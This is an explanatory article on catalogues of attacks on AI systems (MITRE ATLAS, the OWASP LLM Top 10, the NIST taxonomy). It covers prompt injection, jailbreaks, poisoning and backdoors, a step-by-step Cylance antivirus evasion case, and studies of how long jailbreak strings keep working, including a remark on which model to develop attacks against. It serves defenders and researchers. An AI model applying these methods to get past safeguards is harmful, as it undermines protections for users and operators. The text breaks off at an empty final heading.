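# Catalogues of attacks on AI systems: MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP LLM Top 10 and how long their entries last

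## Behaviours, indicators and the ways AI systems are attacked

A catalogue of attacks on AI systems is a published, versioned list in which a security organisation names and describes the ways people attack machine-learning models and the software around them. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps one called ATLAS. OWASP, an international organisation best known for its list of web-application risks, keeps a Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs), which read and write text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of such attacks. Security teams use these lists to plan tests, decide what to monitor and agree on what terms mean.

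Much of the vocabulary for attacks on AI systems comes from older work on network intrusions, especially MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' behaviour. ATT&CK is based on the idea that intruders change their behaviour more slowly than they change their files and addresses. It is much less obvious that this holds for AI systems, whose developers replace the underlying models every few months.

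### One intrusion at four levels

Suppose an intruder has entered a company's Windows network through one employee's computer and now wants passwords for the other computers. Security analysts can describe the intruder's next step at four levels of detail.

The tactic is the intruder's aim at that stage, here getting hold of credentials. The technique is a general way of achieving that aim. Credential dumping, for example, is copying passwords, or the scrambled forms the computer stores, out of the operating system. ATT&CK divides some techniques into sub-techniques, and one sub-technique of credential dumping is reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles log-ins.

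A procedure is the exact way one intruder carried out a technique. The catalogue's design paper, *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), gives the example of the hacking group APT28 using PowerShell, a scripting tool that comes with Windows, to inject code into the LSASS process and scrape passwords from its memory. A single procedure can involve several techniques. In this example, running PowerShell, injecting code into another process and reading LSASS memory are distinct behaviours with separate entries.

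An indicator is a trace that this one operation left. It might be the hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) of the intruder's script, or the network address where the intruder sent the passwords. If the intruder alters one character of the script, the hash changes, but the procedure stays almost the same and the technique and tactic do not change.

### The Pyramid of Pain

Hashes and addresses are easy to put on a blocklist. The usual argument for also using the upper levels is the Pyramid of Pain, a diagram that the security analyst David Bianco first published in 2013. *The Pyramid of Pain* (Bianco, 2014), the slides of a conference talk, ranks six kinds of evidence by how much work an attacker must do once defenders can recognise them.

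File hashes are at the bottom because they can change even by accident. Network addresses come next, and anyone with a VPN or the anonymising network Tor can get a new one. Domain names require registration and usually a fee, though some providers let attackers automate the switch. The next level is the distinctive traces a program leaves on a machine or in network traffic, such as a misspelled browser name. The attacker's tools are above these, because an attacker who loses one has to find or write another, test it and learn to use it. Tactics, techniques and procedures are at the top because, in Bianco's account, they reflect the attacker's training, and retraining even once is probably harder than any of the other changes.

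He illustrates the principle with a story about the tools level. An incident-response team encountered the same intrusion tool repeatedly for more than a year. Its network front end was an add-on, so the attackers could easily change how it communicated, and detection rules written for the old traffic would then miss it. Eventually the team noticed that the signal the tool sent to keep its connection open came from the back end, which had never changed. They wrote their detection for that signal and could rely on it because the attackers had found the back end awkward to replace.

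The pyramid is also difficult for defenders to apply. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* (2015) acknowledges that behaviour is hard to detect with ordinary tools, because an analyst recognises it only after piecing together the story of an attack. Sqrrl, the security company where Bianco then worked, was selling software for piecing together those stories, so its enthusiasm calls for some caution.

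Nobody disputes that a hash, at the bottom of the pyramid, is easy to change. The claim that techniques, at the top, are hard to change rests on experience. Bianco's slides contain no measurements of how long attackers take to replace a technique compared with an address. Practitioners have nevertheless adopted the idea widely, though that doesn't prove the ranking right. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a method for building detections that are harder to evade. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense released the method in 2023 and based it on Bianco's ranking. The ranking is about how hard things are for an attacker to change, not how long they last. A behaviour lasts until changing it takes no more effort than the attacker will accept, which could be many years or only until somebody automates the change.

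Bianco and MITRE also define tactics, techniques and procedures differently. In Bianco's example of data theft, the tactic is to make encrypted archives and move them to the machine from which the data will leave. The technique is to use a particular encryption method and files of exactly 650,000 bytes, and the procedure is the pair of commands the attacker typed, including the archive's password. By MITRE's definitions, making the archives would be a technique because it is a means, and the aim it serves would be the tactic. From here on, the words have their MITRE meanings. The difference matters because a claim that "techniques last" depends on how much detail someone has included in the technique.

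### How ATT&CK turned behaviour into a matrix

ATT&CK grew out of exercises on a monitored part of MITRE's network, in which one team imitated known intruders and another tried to catch them. Both teams needed a shared description of what real intruders did. MITRE wrote the first version in 2013, released it publicly in 2015 and has revised it since. It reached version 19 in April 2026, according to MITRE's *Version History*.

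The account is laid out as a matrix, with a column for each tactic and the techniques that serve it listed underneath. The column for persistence, the aim of staying in a network, includes a technique called Pre-OS Boot, in which code runs before the operating system starts. Beneath it are its sub-techniques, one for each place where such code can hide. A technique can appear in more than one column if intruders use it for more than one purpose. A security team can mark the techniques it is able to detect, although Strom and colleagues warn that covering every technique is unrealistic and that the matrix makes a poor checklist.

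MITRE deliberately made ATT&CK more detailed than broad models of an attack's stages and more general than databases of exploits. The broad models show what an intruder wants but leave out the individual actions. The databases hold thousands of specific software flaws, often with working code, but include little about when an intruder would use one.

SQL injection shows what this means in practice. The attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly written site passes them to its database, which runs them. Although this is among the most common attacks on websites, Strom and colleagues did not give it its own technique. They made it a detail within a wider one, Exploit Public-Facing Application, because intruders use it to get in through a flaw in a public website and the ways of detecting and preventing its many variants do not differ fundamentally. The wider entry would still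 describe real attacks even if every web developer fixed SQL injection.

ATT&CK's other principle is that its editors draw mostly on publicly reported incidents, so that the catalogue covers what defenders are likely to meet and leaves out theoretical techniques that are too difficult or too useless for anyone to try. The actual rule is somewhat looser than the common summary, which is that real attackers must have used the technique. Under the design paper, the editors can also include behaviour known from non-public reports and behaviour that is probably in use but rarely reported. There is even a category for techniques with no reported use, which the editors can add at their discretion if attackers seem likely to take them up. These typically come from the published work of red teams (specialists who attack a system to test it), which real intruders have borrowed from before.

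This leniency is sensible because victims never disclose most incidents, and published reports on persistent intruders cover Windows far more than Linux or Mac systems. So a technique's absence from ATT&CK is rather weak evidence that nobody uses it. An entry is stronger evidence that attackers do use the technique, but a reader still has to check what it cites.

### The attacks on AI systems

The definitions of AI attack terms here mostly follow *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). It separates predictive AI, which sorts or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

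In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a trained model's input so that the model gives a wrong answer. Small changes to a stop sign have led image classifiers to label it a speed limit sign. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. One form plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a pattern the attacker chose. Poisoning long predates current AI systems. Researchers demonstrated it in 2006 against systems that generate signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 against spam filters.

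Model extraction means sending a model many queries and working out its structure or parameters from the answers, or at least building a substitute that performs about as well. It is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker who knows how a model works can design better ones. Privacy attacks can reveal whether one person's record was in the training data, what share of the records had some sensitive attribute, or part of the data itself. NIST also classes model extraction as a privacy attack, because it exposes information the model's owner meant to keep confidential.

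Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a language model follow instructions its developer did not intend. It is specific to generative models, and the later catalogues give it the most attention. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the input as a user. A common example is a jailbreak, which gets a model to produce something its developer has prohibited. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the input in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else.

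Both forms exploit the same weakness. A language model receives its developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any documents through one channel, and nothing in that channel reliably marks which words are orders and which are material to read. Vassilev and colleagues liken this to the flaw behind SQL injection, where a database executes text it should have stored as data. Programmers can reliably keep commands and data apart in a database query, but no equivalent method for language models comes with a guarantee.

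How much damage an injection can do depends on the system around the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, the application searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input, so anyone who can edit the documents can insert instructions there. An AI agent is a system in which a model repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through software and reads the results. Its tools are the functions it can call, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Agent memory is information that the system stores during one task and gives back to the model in a later one. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden text on the page tells the model to forward the user's email. A chatbot without tools could at worst write a misleading summary, but an agent with access to the mailbox could send the messages. If the instruction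 also gets into the agent's memory, the agent may forward email again in a later task.

### What the catalogues list, and how an entry ages

The three main catalogues list different things. ATLAS follows ATT&CK and lists attacker behaviour. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) describes it as organised into tactics and techniques, with links to documented examples. The OWASP list ranks application risks, and OWASP (2026) presents the latest edition as a guide to the most critical ones for software built on language models. The NIST taxonomy defines attack classes and groups them by the kind of system attacked and by what the attacker wants to break.

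All three catalogues include prompt injection, but each classifies it differently. ATLAS lists it as a step an attacker takes towards a goal, OWASP as a risk that developers have to manage, and NIST as a family of methods in the research literature. A change in OWASP's ranking is therefore poor evidence of a change in attackers' habits, since the editors may just have changed their minds about what developers should fix first.

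Indicators exist for AI systems as well. The exact wording of a known malicious prompt is probably the closest equivalent to a file hash, and it is about as easy to alter. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders need new types of indicator for models and datasets, because the conventional ones miss much of what is specific to AI. They may well be right, but such indicators would need constant renewal, whereas a catalogue may be able to offer something that lasts longer.

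An entry counts as durable here if its description still fits real attacks after the models and products its authors had in mind have changed. An entry can fail this test in three ways.

The name of a catalogue entry may be tied to a product. ATT&CK has a sub-technique called Rundll32, after a trusted Windows program that intruders use to run their own code. If Microsoft removed the program, the name would be obsolete, but intruders would still use the parent technique of hiding behind trusted software.

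An entry's scope may be too narrow. Kiribuchi and colleagues mention System Prompt Leakage among the risks in OWASP's 2025 list. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 list includes "hidden context exposure". Besides a system prompt, an application may give a model retrieved documents and stored memory that the user doesn't see. If the newer entry is a widened version of the older one, the attack persisted but the old definition had become too narrow to cover it.

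Or the attack may stop working. If developers found a sure way to keep instructions apart from data, indirect prompt injection would no longer work, and even a well-written entry on it would be out of date. This kind of ageing is the hardest to establish. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs cryptographers can sometimes give, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work. An attack that fails against this year's model may succeed with different wording, or against another company's model.

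Revision records help to tell these cases apart if one looks at the reason for each change. Renaming an entry without changing its definition suggests that only the label was out of date, while changing its scope suggests that the old boundaries were wrong. Retiring an entry often doesn't mean that the attack is obsolete, because MITRE also retires ATT&CK entries when it merges overlapping ideas or decides that an entry was unnecessary.

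Additions to a catalogue are the easiest changes to misread, because a new entry does not always mean that attackers are doing something new. In 2019 MITRE gave ATT&CK a new tactic, Impact, for attacks that damage or disrupt systems, because ransomware and disk-wiping attacks had become too important to leave out. Intruders were still stealing data, and the tactics that describe theft stayed in the catalogue. Earlier, MITRE had split Collection from Exfiltration even though intruders' behaviour had not changed, because it decided that gathering data and removing it were separate steps that defenders could detect at separate points.

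## How an ATLAS entry is built and what evidence admits it

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of attacks on machine-learning (ML) systems. Microsoft and MITRE published it with contributions from 11 organisations, among them IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), Microsoft's post announcing the matrix, reported that 25 of the 28 businesses the company had surveyed lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems. Security analysts in particular tended to see such attacks as a future problem. The partners wrote the matrix for these analysts and copied the layout of ATT&CK, which many already knew.

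MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), draft documentation from September of that year, explains how the partners adjusted the tactics they copied from ATT&CK. Persistence, for example, now meant staying in the ML part of a company's network, and the other tactics changed in the same way. The partners printed techniques specific to ML systems in orange and those taken directly from ATT&CK in white. They needed both kinds because Microsoft had seen attackers use phishing alongside ML methods, and had found that attackers stole a model to work out how to evade it.

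The partners also wrote that an ordinary software vulnerability belongs to a specific product, whereas attacks on ML exploit limitations inherent in the algorithms. They offered this as a premise and did not test it. If it is true, an attack found in one product should work in some form on others built the same way, which bears on how long entries last.

MITRE opened the ATLAS website in June 2021. According to MITRE's release note, *June 2021* (2021), 14 of the 16 tactics and several techniques in the accompanying data came from version 9 of ATT&CK Enterprise, the part of ATT&CK that deals with company networks.

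### The parts of an entry

ATLAS has the same structure of tactics, techniques and sub-techniques as ATT&CK. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021), which describes the public data repository, also lists mitigations, which are defences against particular techniques, and case studies, which are accounts of incidents or exercises. MITRE publishes all of this as one structured text file and uses the same data for the website.

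Every record has an identifier. AML.TA0006 is the tactic Persistence, AML.T0018 is the technique Manipulate AI Model, and AML.T0018.002 is one of its sub-techniques, Embed Malware. Case studies have identifiers such as AML.CS0003. Other documents can cite a record by its identifier, so the citation doesn't depend on the wording of the record's name.

Manipulate AI Model is a good entry to look at closely. In the July 2026 data file from MITRE (2026), it covers any tampering with a model or with the components packaged alongside it. Its four sub-techniques are:

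- changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training;
- changing its architecture, for example by adding a hidden network that acts as a backdoor;
- hiding ordinary malware in the model file;
- altering the templates that assemble the model's prompts, so that the attacker's instructions can enter every later request.

The technique dates from May 2021, but MITRE added its sub-technique on prompt templates only in July 2026. On the same day, MITRE revised the technique's description, which now mentions the logic that constructs prompts. The editors could file a new attack under an old technique, but apparently had to broaden the technique to include it.

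An entry also lists the platforms it applies to: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI, or "Enterprise" for a company's ordinary systems. If ATT&CK has a counterpart, the entry links to it. Valid Accounts, which means getting in with an existing account's credentials, has such a link and lists only Enterprise. These links now mark the overlap with ATT&CK, as white print did in 2020.

Each entry has a creation date and a modification date, but the modification date is less informative than it looks. The first 52 techniques and sub-techniques in the July 2026 file were all last modified on either 27 May or 31 July 2026. MITRE probably changed something across the whole file rather than rethinking every entry within about two months.

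An ATLAS case study is a sequence of steps, each with a tactic, a technique and a short account of what happened. In one case study, Microsoft specialists set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform, as an exercise. The website PromptRiskDB republishes the record as *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*. The third step is listed under the tactic Collection and the technique AI Artifact Collection, because the team found the model file and the training data it needed. The fifth is listed under AI Attack Staging and White-Box Optimization, because by then the team had its own copy of the model and could search offline for inputs that would fool it.

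The technique pages have shown examples from such steps since October 2021 (MITRE, *October 2021*, 2021), so a reader can start from a general description and check which incidents or exercises support it.

### The two tactics without an ATT&CK counterpart

In the July 2026 file only AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging have no link to an ATT&CK tactic.

AI Model Access is the attacker's aim of reaching a model. Access can mean full knowledge of the model's internals, just the ability to send it queries through a public interface, use of a product that contains the model, or control over the physical surroundings from which the model collects data. Unlike getting into a company network, it may not require a break-in, since a member of the public who opens a chatbot already has a form of access.

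AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on a particular model. The attacker might train a substitute model to practise on, craft deceptive inputs or poison the target. Attackers can do some of this offline, where defenders cannot monitor it, and MITRE notes that working offline makes these steps hard to prevent.

The other 14 tactics are Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration and Impact. MITRE has adapted them to AI unevenly. ATLAS defines Defense Evasion as avoiding detection by security software that uses AI, which is much narrower than avoiding detection in general. It mentions poisoned training data under Persistence, but its definition of Credential Access is about stealing account names and passwords and does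 not mention AI.

### How a submission becomes an entry

In 2020, anyone could propose a change to the matrix by editing a copy of its files on GitHub and asking the partners to adopt the change. Contributors can now use the ATLAS website. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes new workflows for proposing techniques, mitigations, case studies and other updates. The workflows came out of Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. Sixteen companies contributed to the project, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase.

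When somebody uploads a case study, the website checks the file against a schema, a formal description of the format a record must have. This check can catch a badly formed record, but it cannot establish that the attack took place or that the contributor chose the right technique. Somebody at MITRE presumably has to judge both. Cunningham and Dotter describe how to submit a proposal but give no criteria for accepting one.

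ATT&CK is more explicit. Its submissions page, MITRE's *Contribute*, asks for a description of the behaviour, evidence that real attackers used it, the closest existing entry and an explanation of how the two differ. The editors use many contributions to strengthen existing entries instead of creating new ones. This probably helps entries last, because contributors have to say why a new variation isn't just another example of an existing entry.

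Some ATLAS submissions concern serious crimes. A MITRE fact sheet (2023) cites a submitted case study of an attack on a facial-recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, with losses of more than $77 million. Other material comes from companies that work directly with MITRE, such as Zenity, which helped develop a batch of entries on AI agents in September 2025.

MITRE has moved ATLAS to monthly releases and introduced rapid response reports on new incidents, while ATT&CK's content changes roughly every six months. With monthly releases, defenders learn about new attacks sooner, but the editors have less time to find out whether those attacks still work on the next generation of models.

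### Feasible, demonstrated and realized

Since September 2025 each technique has had a maturity level, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives three levels:

- **Feasible**: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated**: it has been effective in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
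- **Realized**: a hostile actor has used it in a real incident against such a system.

Of the first 52 entries in the July 2026 file (AML.T0000 to AML.T0020), 24 are realized, 22 demonstrated and 6 feasible. A larger share of techniques (11 of 19) than sub-techniques (13 of 33) is realized, as one would expect, since more incidents fit a broader description.

These 52 do not represent the whole catalogue. The May 2026 file had 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026), and the low-numbered ones lean towards preparations for an attack, such as reading research papers and renting servers. Attackers have had five years to use the 36 entries that date from May 2021, yet only 16 of those are realized, compared with 8 of the 16 that MITRE added later. The numbers are small, but they suggest that entries do not simply move from feasible to realized as they get older. MITRE may now add entries more often in response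 to incidents.

That makes it questionable to use the maturity filter on the ATLAS website as Cunningham and Dotter suggest, to prioritise "emerging versus mature threats". At least two of the entries labelled feasible describe behaviour that is not new. In Journals and Conference Proceedings, the attacker reads published papers to learn how a company's AI works. In Serverless, the attacker runs code on short-lived cloud services to make it harder to trace, and the entry links to an ATT&CK sub-technique because this behaviour is already familiar from ordinary intrusions. In both entries the label seems to reflect how little evidence ATLAS has of the behaviour in attacks on AI systems, and to have little to do with how difficult or new the behaviour is.

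A parent technique's label can also mislead. Manipulate AI Model is labelled realized, but its only realized sub-technique is Embed Malware, which involves ordinary malicious code in a model file. Poison AI Model, which covers changing a model's weights, is only demonstrated. A reader who sees only the parent's label might wrongly conclude that attackers have been caught altering weights, so anyone planning defences would need to look at the sub-techniques.

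None of the three definitions mentions time, which is the more important limit for judging durability. By MITRE's wording, one incident is enough to make a technique realized, even if the product involved no longer exists. A technique labelled feasible, meanwhile, might exploit a weakness that every current model has. The labels are evidence that something happened at least once, but judging whether it would happen again requires other evidence.

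### Whether research attacks belong in the catalogue

ATT&CK's editors exclude hypothetical techniques, laboratory proofs of concept and behaviour that only red teams have used, according to the contributions page. This is stricter than ATT&CK's design paper, which left some room for techniques with no reported use, so a few older entries may have been admitted without any.

ATLAS has never required that criminals be using an attack before it is listed, although some descriptions suggest otherwise. The draft documentation of 2020 said that "only known bad is listed", and Microsoft announced that the partners had vetted the contents as effective against production systems. In practice, "known bad" meant known to work, whether or not criminals were using it. MITRE's *ATLAS*, an early description, included "the state of the possible from academic research" among the catalogue's sources. A later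 description, Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS*, mentions only observed attacks and realistic demonstrations. The catalogue still contains the feasible entries, so the rule has not tightened as much as the later description suggests.

Only one of the six case studies in the 2020 documentation would have qualified under ATT&CK's present rule, because the other five did not involve people who meant harm. In the qualifying case, Twitter users banded together to corrupt Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and the company had to withdraw it within 24 hours. In another case, an outside researcher got into the code repository of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, because of a misconfiguration. Two researchers reproduced GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI had not yet released, and others evaded an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint.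 In the remaining two cases, teams at Microsoft and Bosch attacked their own companies' systems.

There is also direct evidence that attackers borrow from research. ATLAS has a sub-technique for obtaining published implementations of attacks on AI, including from software libraries built for research, and lists its maturity level as "realized". If attackers collect this code, defenders have good reason to learn what it can do before it is used in an incident.

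On the other hand, an experimenter often has advantages that an outsider lacks, such as a copy of the model's weights, and can choose a target on which the attack works well. A defender who takes every entry equally seriously may spend money on attacks that nobody has a reason to carry out. Research also produces many attacks that worked on one model in one year. A catalogue that admits them freely could fill up with the short-lived exploits that ATT&CK's approach was meant to leave out.

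Applying ATT&CK's rule to the first 52 entries would remove 28 of them, including training a copy of a private model from its answers and poisoning a model's weights. Valid Accounts and renting infrastructure would stay, and so would two AI-specific techniques, evading a model and poisoning its training data, since both are realized. The catalogue would be much less useful as a guide to what is different about AI systems. With so few public incident reports, admitting research attacks and labelling them seems the better choice, as long as readers don't treat a feasible entry as a record of what attackers do.

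### A worked case: evading Cylance's antivirus

In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber published a way to get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs as harmless or malicious. They appended certain strings of text to malicious files. The researchers reported that this worked on about 85% of the malicious files they tested, while Cylance reported 50% in its own tests. MITRE added the case to the original matrix, and it is now AML.CS0003 in ATLAS.

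The record, which PromptRiskDB republishes as *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, has six steps. The researchers started with Cylance's public talks and patent submissions. They also had access to the product and switched on its verbose logging, which revealed how it scored files. From those scores they worked out which attributes counted for or against a file, and discovered that a second model could override the main neural network if it classified the file as harmless. They then made malicious files that the second model would classify as harmless, and the product let them through.

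The table lists the tactic for each step. The capitalised techniques have definitions in the July 2026 file that fit the step, and the two in lower case are plain descriptions. The last column is for a hypothetical company that has replaced Cylance with another machine-learning antivirus product.

| Tactic | Technique | Specific to Cylance | With a different product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Search Open Technical Databases | Cylance's talks and patent submissions | Holds if the new vendor also publishes technical details |
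| AI Model Access | using a product that contains the model | The Cylance software | Holds if attackers can obtain the new product |
| Discovery | reading the model's scores | The verbose logging | Holds only if the new product exposes its scores somewhere |
| Resource Development | Adversarial AI Attacks | The second model and its power to overrule | The attacker has to work out the new scoring from scratch |
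| AI Attack Staging | Craft Adversarial Data | The particular strings | The strings fail, but adding harmless-looking content may work |
| Defense Evasion | Evade AI Model | Nothing | Holds if the new model also has features that attackers can manipulate |

The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, reached a similar judgement at the time. Cylance had issued a patch within three days that added controls against tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In the center's note, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder wrote that the patch should stop the specific strings and make similar ones harder to find. But they thought the remaining features would almost certainly still let an attacker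 evade detection, and that the researchers' method for finding such features would probably work on other machine-learning security products.

The two said they based this prediction on neural networks that people had fooled in other fields, such as face recognition, and that they knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes deception harder. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, one of the Skylight researchers similarly suspected that products from Deep Instinct or Endgame could be open to the same process, "but probably not the exact same method".

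The Proofpoint case in the original matrix is better evidence, because the product really was different. Proofpoint's filter judged emails and wrote its scores into their headers. The researchers collected those scores, used them to train a copy of the model, and searched the copy for weaknesses, which they used to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably. Like the Cylance attack, this one began with a product that revealed its scores and ended with an input built to exploit them, although the Cylance strings would have been useless here and there was no verbose log to switch on. Two cases are not many, and researchers carried out both, but they at least show the same general techniques working against products from different companies. That is more evidence than the 2020 documentation offered for its claim about inherent limitations.

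Evade AI Model would no longer describe the attack if the company replaced Cylance with a scanner that only looked for the signatures of known malware, because there would be no model to evade. The Skylight researchers recommended a hybrid that used machine learning mainly for unknown files and checked its verdicts by older methods. Against such a product, an attacker would still have to fool the model, but that might not be enough to get the file through.

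## Attack strings, methods, techniques and tactics: which level lasts

The strings that got malware past Cylance would have been useless against Proofpoint's email filter, although the same general techniques worked on both. Researchers have since tested attacks on language models often enough to measure this difference between strings and techniques. In indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker who wants a company's AI agent to send out confidential files might plant instructions in an email that the agent will read.

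The attack string is the exact text of that email, which counts as an indicator. The method is the attacker's way of producing such texts, for example a template with a gap for the request, or a program that keeps rewriting failed attempts. On the Pyramid of Pain, the method would be close to the attacker's tools. The technique is prompt injection, and the tactic is Exfiltration, the aim of getting the data out. Jailbreaks divide up the same way, though the tactic may differ. Krawczyk and colleagues mention them under Privilege Escalation, since the attacker is trying to gain permissions that the system would normally withhold.

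The evidence suggests that attack strings become much less effective when the model changes, and that methods last longer if they adapt to the target. The technique has so far outlasted the defences that researchers have seriously tried to break. The tactic, stealing data, is hardly at risk of becoming obsolete, because people will want to steal data as long as it is valuable.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, which depends on who or what judges the attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested jailbreaks written in languages with little text online. The success rate was 96.0% when a program searched the answers for keywords and 2.7% when a language model judged them. Comparing models or attacks within one study is therefore much safer than comparing rates from different studies.

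### How long a string keeps working

The best evidence on how long attack strings last comes from a competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents built on 13 models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) retried 2,679 of the successful texts on all 13 models and two others. The texts worked 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

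Part of that gap arises because the researchers chose some of the texts for having already worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none for having worked against Gemini 3 Pro. But they took at most nine texts per model for each of the 41 scenarios, so no more than 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, too few to explain most of the difference. Most of these strings apparently stopped working after a single model generation, though about one in six still worked.

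Attack strings are also unreliable against a model that hasn't changed. When the researchers repeated strings that had worked, many failed on the same model, so part of any decline in their success rate over time is due to chance.

The attack string that works best can change from one model to the next, even when the new model is no improvement. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took small models that other researchers had trained several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Chang and colleagues gave all the models the same safety training and tried 91 jailbreak templates on them. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on a model from another run in only 27% of comparisons. When two models came from the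 same run and differed only in the seed of the safety training, the figure was 67%.

Chang and colleagues also took the 10% of their prompts that worked best on one model and found that they still worked about 93% as often on a model from another training run with the same data. So a new training run changes the ranking of the strong attacks but leaves most of them fairly strong. These models had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and all got the same safety training. A company that releases a new model usually changes the safety training too, and may include known attacks in it.

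How well a string transfers to other models depends heavily on which model the attacker developed it against. In the Gray Swan data, the 44 texts that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the texts that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) describes the same asymmetry. Injections that hijacked an agent built on GPT-5 also succeeded against other models in 82.5% of those tasks on average. An attacker who wants a string to last should therefore develop it against the most robust model available.

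The Gray Swan figures may exaggerate transfer, because contestants could adapt a text that had worked on one model for another, and 44 texts is a small sample. Still, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition, also found that attacks on robust models generalised well. It found similar weaknesses in models from the same company, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so an update does not always cause a drop as large as the one between the two Gemini models.

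Jailbreaks that circulated online in 2023 seem to have changed more slowly. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from early 2023 and tested it on jailbreaks from the next nine months. The share it missed rose sharply, from 0.2% to 5.5%, but it still caught more than nine in ten. They drew part of their data at random from a public website, favouring jailbreaks with the most votes, so the mix may not match what attackers used. They also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

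Public collections may also leave out the best attacks. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that people with a strong jailbreak have a reason to save it for a more capable model, because using it gives defenders a chance to respond. If so, the strings in public datasets probably stop working sooner than the ones attackers keep to themselves, though this is hard to check.

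### Fixed and adaptive methods

Researchers invent methods quickly. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 200 catalogued jailbreak attacks. If the catalogues listed each one as a separate technique, they would be out of date almost at once.

*JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 published methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families. Success generally fell on newer models, most clearly within a single family. Some methods also did much worse than first reported. These typically reword a harmful request or split it into parts, and the model would agree to the new version without providing what the original request asked for. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also could not reproduce some published success rates. Part of the apparent ageing may therefore come from original success rates that were too high.

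The more interesting difference is between methods that apply a fixed formula and those that react to the target. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three recent Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. Some attacks used fixed templates that encoded the request, split it up or wrapped it in a standard role-play. In the persuasion attack, an attacking model rewrote the request once, without seeing any reply. In the two adaptive attacks, the attacking model read the target's replies and tried again. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful.

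| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Persuasion, one rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | not tested |
| Search through many rewrites | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The comparison somewhat favors the adaptive methods, because each search could try several prompts per request while each template got only one try. But even if every success had been on a different request, the six templates together would have succeeded on only about 1% of requests against Opus 4.8. The adaptive attacks usually succeeded within one or two rewrites, so they didn't need much more effort.

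The table also shows that newer models are not always more robust. Fable 5.1 came after Fable 5 and did worse under both attacks Franco tried on it. But he attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer model, which could explain some of the difference. The study is a white paper that relies on a tool from Franco's own laboratory, so an independent replication would be useful.

Simple methods can last too if they rely on something general. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition entries into 27 strategies, and two of the three most successful were forms of pressure that researchers had described years earlier, such as promising the model rewards or threatening it with penalties. However, the best strategies varied by kind of agent, and only one ranked in the top three for all three kinds: agents that write code, agents that call tools and agents that operate a computer screen.

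### Defences against attackers who adapt

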